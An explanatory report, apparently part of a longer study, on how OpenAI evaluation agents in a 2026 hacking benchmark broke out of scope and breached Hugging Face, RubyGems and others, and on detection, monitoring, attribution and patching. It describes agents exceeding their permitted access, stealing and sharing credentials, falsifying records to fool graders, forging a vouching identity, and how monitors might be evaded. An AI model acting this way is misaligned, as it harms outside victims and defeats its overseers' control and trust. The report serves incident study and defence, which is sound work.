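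The outside investigation could not answer this question because its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and what the agents would have done in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues also could not query the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either.

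## How is unintended access noticed?

An agent's operator can read its reasoning and every command it issues, if anyone looks, while the owner of a system the agent enters sees only the requests that arrive, usually among many harmless ones. In July 2026, OpenAI had access to more evidence than Hugging Face, but Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. OpenAI eventually found it through an alert about something else.

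### OpenAI's three alerts

Some OpenAI staff had noticed a problem well before July. OpenAI reports that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board on the package server, and saw internet access that the rules did not allow. According to Willison's timeline, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, the company began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June. This was apparently the research model that later carried out most of the intrusion, and both the board and the route to the internet were still available while it trained.

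The first alert came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool detected a port sweep (a program checking many machines for open connections) in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and understood much of what was happening, including that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons. They may have thought the test was behaving more or less normally, since scanning is normal in a hacking exercise and nothing had broken yet. But agents had made themselves administrators of the server the evening before, and they ran their first confirmed commands on it two days later.

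The second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had brought the server down. Responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, unauthorised storage areas and add-ons that could run commands. They treated this as a break-in and rebuilt the server, but this did not address the agents' tendency to look for ways around it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point or see why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

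OpenAI's controls blocked some escape attempts. The rebuilt server refused three requests for outside addresses on 6 July, and on 9 July the network rules stopped an agent that had taken over its virtual machine. OpenAI's list of events includes no alert from either. A refused connection is weak evidence of an escape attempt, because misconfigured software often causes them, but these came from an environment that agents had escaped days or weeks earlier. OpenAI has since added controls that should raise an alert whether an attempt succeeds or fails.

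The third alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, concerned unusual requests to OpenAI's identity systems from roles tied to the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read the 956 secrets, which included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used those credentials, but an intruder who holds them could potentially interfere with the next alert.

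By then the agents had been on the internet, on and off, for eleven and a half days, and six days had passed since Hugging Face cut them off. OpenAI's sensors had raised no alarm about the attack on Hugging Face, and the company discovered its role only because later agents attacked OpenAI's own systems.

### Monitoring an agent's reasoning

Staff learned about network traffic, a failed server and odd requests from these alerts, and had to work out the cause themselves. The agents had often written down the cause in their chain of thought, the working text that a reasoning model produces before it acts. Chain-of-thought monitoring means automatically reading that text, usually along with the model's actions.

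An agent's reasoning helps because the same command can serve different purposes. An agent that downloads a dataset to do its task and one that downloads it to copy the answers may send identical requests, but they will usually write different things beforehand. A monitor may also catch a plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI's monitors check the reasoning, tool calls and longer sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around security controls.

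OpenAI had used such monitors for some time, but mainly on its staff's coding agents, not on research workloads such as ExploitGym. It has now added them to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The system is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most severe flags, it pages someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a flag is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on ending evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

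The rule about pausing may matter more than the monitor. On 27 June, staff had an alert and a fairly accurate explanation of it, but they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was mistaken to keep the run going.

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It does not give an exact time, which matters for the other victims. A worker at Hugging Face first disclosed secrets early on 11 July, three days after agents had reached the internet. An alert 25 hours before that disclosure might have protected Hugging Face, but by then agents had already taken over the Modal customer's container and the stranger's storage account.

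The claim also rests on a retrospective test by the company that built the monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight made its reviews better at finding the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. A monitor will probably do well on a case its designers have just spent weeks studying. Outside researchers could test the monitor more fairly on incidents that the designers had not seen, mixed in with ordinary runs.

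### Reviewing a tool call before it runs

An alert from a chain-of-thought monitor may come after the harm has begun, since OpenAI's target allows half an hour for the alert alone. Tool-call review happens earlier. In Codex's "auto-review" mode, for example, the harness holds any call that needs elevated permissions until a second model has examined it.

OpenAI ran this reviewer on a set of recorded runs from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company calls the experiments preliminary and does not say how many runs it used. Flagging most dangerous actions would be a good result for noticing an intrusion, because one flag is enough to bring a person to look at the run. It would be less effective for stopping one, because these agents rarely gave up and an agent can try another version of a refused call. Replaying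 old records also can't show how the agents would have responded to being blocked.

The reviewer also examines only calls for elevated permissions, so it might have missed the July message board, which agents built by creating folders on a server they were allowed to contact. An unattended evaluation has no user to confirm a risky call, so a developer who wants the same protection there must have the harness refuse the call or ask staff about it.

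### Why most alerts can be false

OpenAI's two claims are about how much misconduct its systems would have caught. Neither includes a false-alarm rate, which matters greatly when misconduct is rare. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a developer runs agents 1,000,000 times, and in 100 of those runs an agent reaches something outside its scope. A monitor catches 90% of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other runs.

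| | Out-of-scope access | No out-of-scope access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 5,000 | about 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 994,900 | about 994,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of about 5,090 alerts (1.8%) are true. Spending half an hour on each alert would take staff more than 2,500 hours, which is over a year of work for one person. They would probably also start to read less carefully after the first fifty or so false alarms in a row.

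Catching all 100 cases would raise the share of true alerts only to 2%. Cutting false flags by 90% would raise it to about 15%. The proportion of runs that contain out-of-scope access matters even more. If the original monitor watched 1,000 hacking tests and 100 of them contained such access, it would produce 90 true alerts and four or five false ones, so about 95% of its alerts would be true.

A developer with few staff therefore has good reason to monitor its riskiest tests first, but it also needs to monitor routine tasks. The agents that flooded RubyGems in May were filling in tables and preparing reports, so a monitor that covered only hacking exercises would have missed them.

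### What Hugging Face's sensors picked up

Hugging Face couldn't read the agents' reasoning, and its platform receives odd uploads and failed requests all the time. Its sensors record far more events than its staff can review. A language model therefore sorts likely threats from routine noise and looks for related signals. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face said this system uncovered the attack by connecting several signals.

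The timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July describes the system less favorably. According to noze's summary, several layers of the company's security had produced signals, but the system did not combine them during the attack. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) quotes a passage stating that the system "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality" and alert the on-call team. The two accounts can both be true if the model connected the signals late or gave the result too low a priority.

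Agents took the first secrets early on Saturday 11 July. The following Thursday, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday, the day it cut the agents off. It has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day, including weekends.

Human analysts might also have missed the early signs. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 recorded actions failed, and the few that worked were easy to overlook among them. Rob T. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In an article for SANS, a security training organisation, he explains that the agents' reconnaissance appeared as a series of low-confidence probes, each too minor to escalate.

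The agents were also fairly careful not to break things. According to Fortune, Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the timeline, said that every destructive command they sent to cloud services used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out. An alarm triggered by deletions would therefore not have gone off.

Elastic, which sells security software, recommends watching for outcomes an intruder can hardly avoid. In this case, they would include an upload-processing program starting a command shell, a process gathering stored credentials, and someone using those credentials from an unfamiliar place. Elastic replayed the published intrusion through its own product with mock data, and its language-model tool joined the separate alerts into one chain. This is some evidence that such a tool can connect the events of a known attack, but it is harder to pick them out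 of a live platform's ordinary traffic over a weekend.

Elastic also lists behaviors that Hugging Face's responders took as signs that the intruder was an agent. The intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed commands, and left benchmark terms in its searches. A badly written script might do the first two. Elastic advises using such signs as context for other evidence, not as a reason to block activity.

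A threat-intelligence service outside both companies had part of the evidence while the attack was going on. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how the service found two public repositories where the agents were storing their work. It catalogued 544 files and other objects and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files. The upload times run from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning, which includes the hours when the agents moved from a single worker to the clusters. The service collected the material automatically, so it may not have known at the time what it had. The material is still a useful check on the later reconstructions because the service gathered it independently of both companies.

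### Investigating with an open-weight model

After detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face needed to know what the agents had touched, which credentials they held and whether they were still inside. Reviewing more than 17,000 events by hand would have taken days, and any stolen credential that Hugging Face had overlooked would have remained usable during that time.

Hugging Face used language models for the job. It first tried leading commercial models through their providers' services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. An investigator has to submit real attack commands, malicious code and stolen credentials, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Hugging Face ran it on its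 own machines, which also kept the attack data and the credentials inside the company.

According to a summary reprinted by Schneier on Security, the investigators matched the agents' actions to commands and to answers submitted for the exercise, and sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups of related activity. Hugging Face says the models did in hours what would usually have taken days.

Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had split up, compressed and scrambled what they sent. noze reports that a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reproducing the agents' key. Revoking only those would have left the intruder with the other three quarters. As a precaution, Hugging Face also began replacing secrets beyond those it had identified.

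The model that read the 17,000 events may have misread some of them. METR's and Redwood's investigators caught several errors that GPT-5.6 Sol made in similar work on OpenAI's transcripts. Hugging Face could compare the agents' logs with its own, so its broad sequence of events is more reliable than its interpretation of any one command.

At the time, Hugging Face guessed that the attackers' model was either a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. In fact, OpenAI had switched off its own cyber filters for the test, so safety filters had hindered the investigation but not the attack. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models. It advises defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it.

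Providers could instead approve trusted investigators for exceptions. In his SANS article, Lee doubts that this is enough, because in an emergency an exception process can't replace a model the team has already tested. He has a point about speed, but keeping such a model ready is easier for Hugging Face, whose business is hosting models, than for a small company. A volunteer who maintains a software library is unlikely to have a large model and the machines to run it.

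### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a false password or access token planted where an intruder is likely to find it. No legitimate program has a reason to use it, so any use is strong evidence of an intruder. If each machine has a different decoy, the defender can also tell which machine the intruder has reached. Decoys would reduce false alarms, although a security scanner or a curious employee may still trigger one.

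In its Black Hat talk, OpenAI recommended that defenders use decoys. Cox quotes its argument that an agent that can't tell whether a credential is real must spend time deciding whether to risk using it, and that "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker". OpenAI's plans for its own research environment include similar tripwires. Lee's post-mortem also recommends decoys, partly because agents can't easily distinguish a planted credential from a valid one.

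Cox, who works for Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, goes through eleven stages of the incident, six at OpenAI and five at Hugging Face, and names a Tracebit product that might have raised an alarm at each. This is a thought experiment, since nobody had placed those decoys, and Cox acknowledges that a vendor would naturally expect them to work.

The agents' recorded behaviour is better evidence of whether they would have tried a decoy credential. The agent that found exposed Hugging Face tokens on 10 July tested them before sharing them. The next day, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to the board 26 minutes after a worker first disclosed its secrets, and other agents then used them. Agents that test and share credentials this freely would probably have tried a decoy within hours, which could have given Hugging Face a clear alarm on the Saturday.

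It is less certain how long decoys would keep working. The agents exchanged discoveries constantly, so if one had recognised a decoy, it could have warned hundreds of others. Attackers can also train or instruct an agent to expect decoys. Tracebit argues that suspicion still slows an agent down and uses computing power. This is plausible, but a controlled test of agents in systems with and without decoys would be much stronger evidence than any of these arguments.

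Cox also describes "context bombs", decoys containing text meant to trigger the safety filters of the attacker's model and so stop the agent. Cox does not know whether they would have worked in July, but they seem unlikely to have done much because OpenAI had turned off the cyber filters on these agents.

In a hacking evaluation, decoy credentials belong on the systems around the exercise, such as the package server, where an agent that uses them has clearly exceeded its scope. The exercise may require the agent to find and use a password, so a decoy inside the simulated network could flag correct behaviour as a violation.

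### Records that mislead

Even after an alarm, investigators may not be able to tell what an agent's traces mean. Lee writes in the SANS article that the agents left long monologues and pieces of benchmark code across Hugging Face's systems, and that responders could not tell some of this code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies instead of trying to settle every case. The agents probably did not intend to mislead anyone. They had been working on exploits for a test, and their working material looked like an attack because it would have been an attack in other settings.

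Some agents tried to falsify records to fool the automatic grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. Monitoring depends on keeping agents from accessing those logs, which is harder once the agents have administrator access and the credentials of security tools, as they did on 19 July.

A developer can protect the log of an agent's actions in this way, but the agent writes its own reasoning. That reasoning is not reliable evidence of what a model believes, as Anthropic conceded about Claude. Training could make it less reliable. OpenAI plans to use rewards that discourage misconduct in more of its training, and if those rewards depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, the model might learn to carry out a forbidden plan without writing it down. The July agents wrote very explicitly about their attempts at deception, so OpenAI's retrospective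 results may not hold for models that write less openly.

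## How is an intrusion traced to an agent, a model and a developer?

Hugging Face could describe the July intrusion in some detail before it could identify the intruder. When it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward five days later.

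Attribution means establishing which agent, model and organisation were behind an action. It involves four questions, and an investigator can answer some of them without the others:

- Was the actor automated?
- Whose infrastructure did it use?
- Which model drove it?
- Which organisation ran it?

### What evidence answers each question

An intruder's behaviour can show that it is automated. Hugging Face saw thousands of small steps at machine speed from short-lived sandboxes, and by 16 July it had written that an autonomous agent system drove the intrusion "end to end". Speed alone would have shown only that software was involved, because ordinary attack scripts are also fast. Unlike a simple script, an agent also improvises, for instance by rewriting a command after it fails.

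Network addresses, hostnames and account names lead investigators to infrastructure, but its owner may be another victim. Much of the traffic at Hugging Face came through a Modal customer's container, which held software labelled CyberGym, the name of a hacking benchmark. On 30 July Hugging Face corrected its account of the third parties involved. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that an unknown party had deployed and labelled the software, which differed from the real CyberGym. According to Hugging Face's summary, reprinted by Schneier on Security, the maintainers of ExploitGym also had no part in running OpenAI's evaluation.

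Outsiders find it hard to identify the model because several models could issue the same commands. Neither of Hugging Face's guesses on 16 July was quite right. A developer that has kept its run records can look up which model was responsible, so OpenAI could attribute particular steps to its research model or to GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, refers only to "a combination of OpenAI models".

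Identifying the model does not show which organisation ran it. The agent that tried to plant a backdoor in a GitHub project in July used Anthropic's Mythos 5, but the UK's AI Security Institute was running the agent. Recognising a harness such as ARTEX helps even less, because anyone can download it and connect a model of their choice. To find the operator, investigators usually need matching records from the victim and the operator.

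### The matches on 20 July

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's responders did not at first connect it to Hugging Face.

OpenAI analysed a file that an earlier ExploitGym run had used at Organization 1, the outside storage service, and identified the account its agents had been using there. The files it preserved from that account included credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July to have them revoked, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. According to Willison's timeline, which draws on OpenAI's Black Hat talk, this was when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the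 hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1.

The credentials linked the files in the account to the theft at Hugging Face. The strength of this link depends on the kind of credentials. If they were publicly exposed user tokens, two unrelated intruders could have picked up the same ones, but hardly anyone could have held a production credential taken from one of Hugging Face's workers. OpenAI's report does not specify the kind, and says only that the match made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident.

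The hostname is stronger evidence because it identifies one machine, and few outsiders would have had reason to know what OpenAI called an internal package server. Finding it in Hugging Face's evidence suggests that the intruder's requests or scripts had involved that server. Hugging Face may not have recognized the name until it compared evidence with OpenAI, which would explain why it had not named a suspect. But a hostname doesn't show who was using the machine. An outside attacker who had broken into OpenAI could have used the server as a relay, and OpenAI's responders had thought they were dealing with a break-in when they found an unknown administrator account on 5 July.

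The storage account belonged to a stranger whose credentials were in a public archive, so it did not identify the intruder by itself. But two investigations that began with different victims both led to it, which would be very unlikely if the intruders were different.

Together, the matches made it hard to doubt that a single campaign had affected both companies, but they did not completely rule out an outsider who had broken into both. OpenAI could rule that out because it had evidence that Hugging Face lacked. It had already traced the activity on its own systems to an ExploitGym run, and it had transcripts of what the agents had done.

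The companies' first public accounts differed on how the agents got in. OpenAI wrote of stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset, and The Record called the two attack paths materially different. OpenAI's August report reconciles the accounts by explaining that the agents had used exposed user credentials together with flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, and that each company had at first emphasised the part it knew best.

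### How outsiders connected RubyGems to OpenAI

Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx attributed the RubyGems flood to OpenAI. They had to work from the public packages, and they based their case partly on an investigation of another site that they had published with a colleague a week earlier.

For that investigation, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) collected about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on the German site DseWiki. Around half the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, and much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays Reuters. Neither clue is strong, because an agent can choose any username and Azure has many customers besides OpenAI.

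The researchers found stronger evidence in the wiki's public log of visitors. Addresses related to OpenAI first visited on 21 June. The agents had edited on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July. Thirty-three OpenAI-related addresses visited on 26 June. Curious employees might have made these visits, but the halt in editing suggests that OpenAI ran the agents, because only the organisation running them could switch them off. The timing might still be a coincidence, for instance if the run was due to end that day. OpenAI at first told Reuters that it could not respond to findings it had not seen. Three days after the findings came out, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the company had since acknowledged the agents were its own.

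That admission gave the researchers a known set of OpenAI agents to compare with the ones at RubyGems. The table lists the main evidence from Kitts and colleagues, including passages that The Hacker News quotes.

| Evidence in the packages | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| A text detector judged the packages they tried to be entirely AI-generated | Any company's model could have written them, and detectors make mistakes |
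| Hundreds of names contain "oai", and 15 packages give "oai" as the author | Anyone can type a name, and customers also run agents on OpenAI's models |
| 1,397 packages mention a web-reading service that the wiki agents used heavily | The service is open to the public |
| Many packages mention a domain that the wiki agents used for test posts | The domain is reserved for examples, and programmers everywhere use it |
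| Packages from June sought 49 of the same files as the wiki agents | Little, unless both groups had been given the same tasks |

The names seem to implicate OpenAI, but they are weak evidence of who ran the agents, because a customer's agent running on an OpenAI model might label its work in the same way. Willison finds the resemblance to the wiki agents most convincing. The strongest part of that resemblance is the 49 shared files, since two unrelated groups were unlikely to look for so many of the same documents.

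However, the shared files connect the wiki agents only with the 83 packages of 18 June, not with the more than 2,000 published on 11 and 12 May. The May agents were after different files, mostly British council data, which were similar in type to the wiki agents' material but not the same. The case for a link was therefore weakest for the May packages, which were the ones that made RubyGems close registration.

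OpenAI's statement, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, confirmed that the researchers had identified the right organisation. It does not identify the model or list the packages, so a few of the packages could still be someone else's spam. It also does not show that every clue was reliable, since the conclusion would be right even if the text detector were useless.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff did not realise the company was responsible until the Nightingale Collective, the AI safety group behind both investigations, found the evidence (The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). If they are right, OpenAI failed for four months to find the RubyGems episode in its own records, but did not hide what it knew about it.

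Outsiders are also more likely to catch agents that leave obvious clues. If the RubyGems agents had picked ordinary package names, the researchers would have had much less evidence and might never have looked. The number of cases outsiders have attributed is therefore a poor estimate of the total.

### Tracing Hugging Face activity back to May

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, the independent researcher who first noticed that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems, later found signs of the agents at Hugging Face. According to The Straits Times, he concluded that by 13 May OpenAI's agents had taken over two users' accounts and were uploading oddly formatted files through them. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the activity looked like an attempt to map or test parts of the network, but stressed that they had found no sign of an actual breach.

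Two outside experts agreed with the attribution. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". The other, Von Arx, had helped write the RubyGems and wiki reports, so her agreement is not fully independent. The match in behaviour is also not proof, because other companies' agents might well act in similar ways. It is less likely that someone imitated these agents, since nobody outside OpenAI had yet read about them in May.

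The date is better evidence. OpenAI's August report describes one of its agents using a Hugging Face user's exposed token on 13 May while looking for a protein file. Wiedermann-Möller's evidence shows suspicious activity with users' accounts on the same site that day.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company had disclosed the event of 13 May and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity that Wiedermann-Möller flagged. He did not dispute that the agents were OpenAI's. But OpenAI's report of the event describes one token and a search for a file, while the researcher found two accounts and files that seemed designed to test the servers. The report's other episode, with six tokens, took place on 26 May. Either OpenAI described the event of 13 May too narrowly or the researcher has found a separate one. OpenAI could settle this by comparing the agent's transcript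 with the upload times.

Wiedermann-Möller thinks catching this activity in May could have prevented the July intrusion. That is possible, but OpenAI noticed a message board and forbidden internet access later that month and let both continue.

### The public trail from July

Outsiders have also found part of the July attack in public view. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forman, Kharlov, Tom and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened. On 11 September, Forman, Kharlov and Tom learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their start-up's product in June. While looking into this unrelated incident, they came across chains of shortened web links, in which each link held a fragment of code and the location of the next. One chain, when reassembled, was a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. Another referred to OpenAI's internal Artifactory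 server.

The agents had created almost a million such links. Over two weeks the researchers decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code and data from them, including Hugging Face keys that had been publicly readable for over two months. The reference to Artifactory was weak evidence on its own by September, because OpenAI had already published the server's role and a hoaxer could have copied it. Hugging Face made the case much stronger by confirming that the material matched what its own responders had recovered, which a hoaxer could not have seen. The company had known that the agents used link shorteners, but not about this collection of links.

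### Why shared and stolen credentials hide the actor

A server usually identifies a visitor by the credential it presents. OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for Artifactory, so a log entry under that credential could have come from any of them. To find out who had written each message on the July board, Wijk and colleagues had to match the messages with transcripts, which only OpenAI could supply.

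Stolen credentials are worse for an investigator because they point to a real person who had nothing to do with the intrusion. When agents used the 14 exposed Hugging Face tokens, their activity would have appeared to come from 14 of the platform's own users. Any agent on the message board could use the tokens once they were posted there, and so could anyone else who had found them in public.

Agents also obtained a key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens, which let them make valid administrator tokens. After that, an administrator's name in the server's log did not show who had acted. Tools can also be misleading evidence. The agents that regained control of Artifactory on 19 July used key material and code that earlier agents had left behind, but they ran on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so an investigator who relied on the code would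 have named the wrong model.

### Separate identities and signed requests

The most direct remedy for shared credentials is to give each agent run its own credential, valid only for that run. The server's log then shows which run made each request, and the operator can cut off one agent without stopping the rest. This helps only where the server requires a credential. OpenAI's agents were still able to build a second message board after the shared Artifactory credential was withdrawn in early July, because they used a part of the server that, according to Willison, required no login.

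A credential of this kind also means little to another company's website. Signed web requests are meant to carry an agent's identity further, and work roughly like this:

1. The operator creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other at an address it controls.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to add a signature to each web request.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature against the request.
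4. If they match, the website knows that the request came from someone holding the operator's private key.

The signature is stronger evidence of origin than a package name containing "oai", which anyone can type, because only the holder of the private key can produce it. A site could use the signature to see at once which operator to contact and to set different rules for different operators. If the signature also included a number for the run, the operator could find the right transcript in minutes.

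The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published a method for signing web requests in 2024. OpenAI began signing the requests of its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, checks such signatures under a scheme called Web Bot Auth. Signing remains voluntary, and it is hard to tell how many sites checked signatures in 2026 because they don't have to announce it. Signing a customer product's requests also doesn't help trace agents in training and testing, where most of the large cases began, unless the developer signs those agents' requests too.

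The deeper weakness is that an agent outside its scope doesn't have to use its own identity. In July the agents used strangers' tokens, a stranger's storage account and a Modal customer's container. A request relayed through that container would have carried no OpenAI signature, even if every agent had signed everything it sent. A missing signature is also little reason for suspicion, because people's browsers and most ordinary programs don't sign their requests.

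Developers can reduce this weakness by adding the signature where traffic leaves their network, so that the agent cannot omit it. If OpenAI had signed every request its package server sent this way, Hugging Face might have seen OpenAI's name as early as 8 July. Requests would no longer have carried the signature once the agents were working from someone else's machine, but Hugging Face would have had an earlier lead.

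### Labels and retained logs

On code-sharing sites, a label can show a maintainer that an agent helped to write a change. Some tools add one automatically. Claude Code, for example, lists Claude as a co-author in the record of a change unless the user turns this off. Labels help maintainers decide how closely to read honest contributions. They would not have helped in the UK institute's case, where the agent invented a second person to vouch for its code and rewrote the record after someone objected.

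Tracing an intrusion through retained logs depends less on the agent's cooperation. OpenAI could connect its agents with Hugging Face because it preserved the files from Organization 1, and the wiki investigation was possible because the site kept old versions of its pages. The wiki's record is still incomplete, because DseWiki saves only edits longer than 64 characters and some deleted pages are permanently lost. Forman and colleagues found that agents in the July attack had tried to remove traces of their work, so an operator needs to store its logs where agents cannot reach them.

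Someone also has to search the logs. OpenAI presumably held records of the May training runs when RubyGems closed its registration, but according to Reuters, nobody at OpenAI made the connection until outsiders did. A developer could routinely check its agents' transcripts for the names of outside services the agents had no reason to contact. That would be easier than tracing an intrusion from the victim's side, because the developer already knows which agent, model and run each transcript belongs to.

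## How are the flaws that agents exploit reported and patched?

OpenAI stopped its agents' attacks on JFrog's Artifactory in July partly by removing the product from the affected research environment. JFrog's other customers were still running the same code. Before they were protected, someone had to report the flaws to JFrog, JFrog had to patch them, and each customer had to install the patch.

### From private report to installed patch

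Security researchers usually handle new flaws through coordinated disclosure, which keeps a flaw private until a fix is ready:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor or maintainer.
2. The maintainer reproduces it to confirm that it is real and see how far it reaches.
3. The maintainer writes and tests a fix.
4. An authorised organisation assigns a CVE, a public identifier for that one flaw. JFrog can assign CVEs for its own products.
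5. The maintainer releases a fixed version and publishes an advisory with the severity and affected versions.
6. Users install the new version.

People who find a flaw often set a deadline after which they will publish it, to keep the vendor from ignoring the report. Google's Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, but only seven if attackers are already using it.

When an agent has already exploited a flaw, time passes before anyone reports it. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in how Artifactory handles access tokens, but OpenAI didn't report it to JFrog until 6 July, after responders had found signs of a break-in. OpenAI's staff first had to recognise that what they had taken for test behaviour depended on a flaw in another company's product.

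Secrecy also protects users less in such cases. The agents had shared their methods on a message board and stored attack files on public services, so neither company could rule out that others had the details. But the operator has transcripts of a working attack, which should make the flaw easier to reproduce. OpenAI says it worked with JFrog to reproduce the problems and check the patches.

Installing a patch can take longer than all the steps before it. On 19 July, agents took over one of OpenAI's machines through a flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that was already public. They downloaded an existing exploit and adapted it. By then, OpenAI needed an updated kernel, because reporting the flaw privately would not have protected the machine.

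### The Artifactory releases

JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* lists the fixes for customers who run the software themselves. The table compares these fixes with the attacks that OpenAI describes. OpenAI gives the CVE for the image-cache flaw. The two companies' descriptions of the token and Ruby flaws match closely, but it is less certain which flaw agents used to make outside requests.

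| Type of flaw | First known use by agents | Release with a fix | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server makes requests to addresses a user should not be able to choose | 26 May | 27 July, for three flaws of this type | 62, if one of the three is the same flaw |
| Faulty check of a token's signature | 26 June | 15 July | 19 |
| Writing outside the intended part of the container-image cache | 9 July | 12 August | 34 |
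| Unsafe loading of Ruby package data | 13 July | 27 July | 14 |

The token flaw let an ordinary user obtain a valid administrator token. JFrog fixed it in version 7.146.27, nine days after OpenAI's report, and published the CVE on 27 July. That day it also released version 7.161.15, which fixed nine more CVEs. ToolsLib (2026), relaying BleepingComputer, attributes eight of the nine to OpenAI's findings.

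Version 7.161.15 also replaced the bundled Java software and changed how some customers had to install the product, so upgrading could take considerable work. To make this easier, JFrog also released most of the security fixes for five older branches. JFrog updated cloud customers' servers itself.

JFrog warned that an attacker could combine the July flaws into a critical attack if a customer had turned on Anonymous Access, which lets people use the server without logging in. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. At OpenAI, anyone on the network could read parts of the server's cache without logging in, and research workloads also shared a credential. Exploiting the token flaw required only an ordinary account, so turning off Anonymous Access would not have stopped an agent with an account.

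On 28 August JFrog disclosed a worse flaw, CVE-2026-82329, which could give administrator rights to anyone able to reach the server over the network, even without an account. It affected the default configuration, so customers who had followed the July advice were still exposed. JFrog fixed it in six branches and offered a temporary settings change for customers who could not upgrade quickly. The advisory does not connect this flaw with OpenAI's agents.

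Pixee, a security company, reports that attackers were creating Artifactory administrator tokens within days of a patch. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of those under active attack on 2 September and gave federal agencies until 5 September to deal with it. Judging by the dates, this appears to be the flaw disclosed on 28 August. If so, the attacks began less than a week after the advisory.

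### Why the first repair did not hold

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the requests agents could make. On 8 July, agents regained internet access through a separate flaw.

Artifactory has separate code for many package formats, so fixing a flaw in one format's code can leave a similar flaw in another's. The three outside-request flaws in the July release were in the code for Cargo, Ansible and Terraform. JFrog fixed two more flaws of this type on 25 August. It had already listed one of them under a 21 July release, so the earlier fix may have been incomplete.

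A patch also does not revoke credentials that an intruder has already taken. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July relied on a signing key that earlier agents had obtained through the Ruby flaw. Patching the flaw after the key was taken would not have stopped them, because their token would have worked until the key was replaced.

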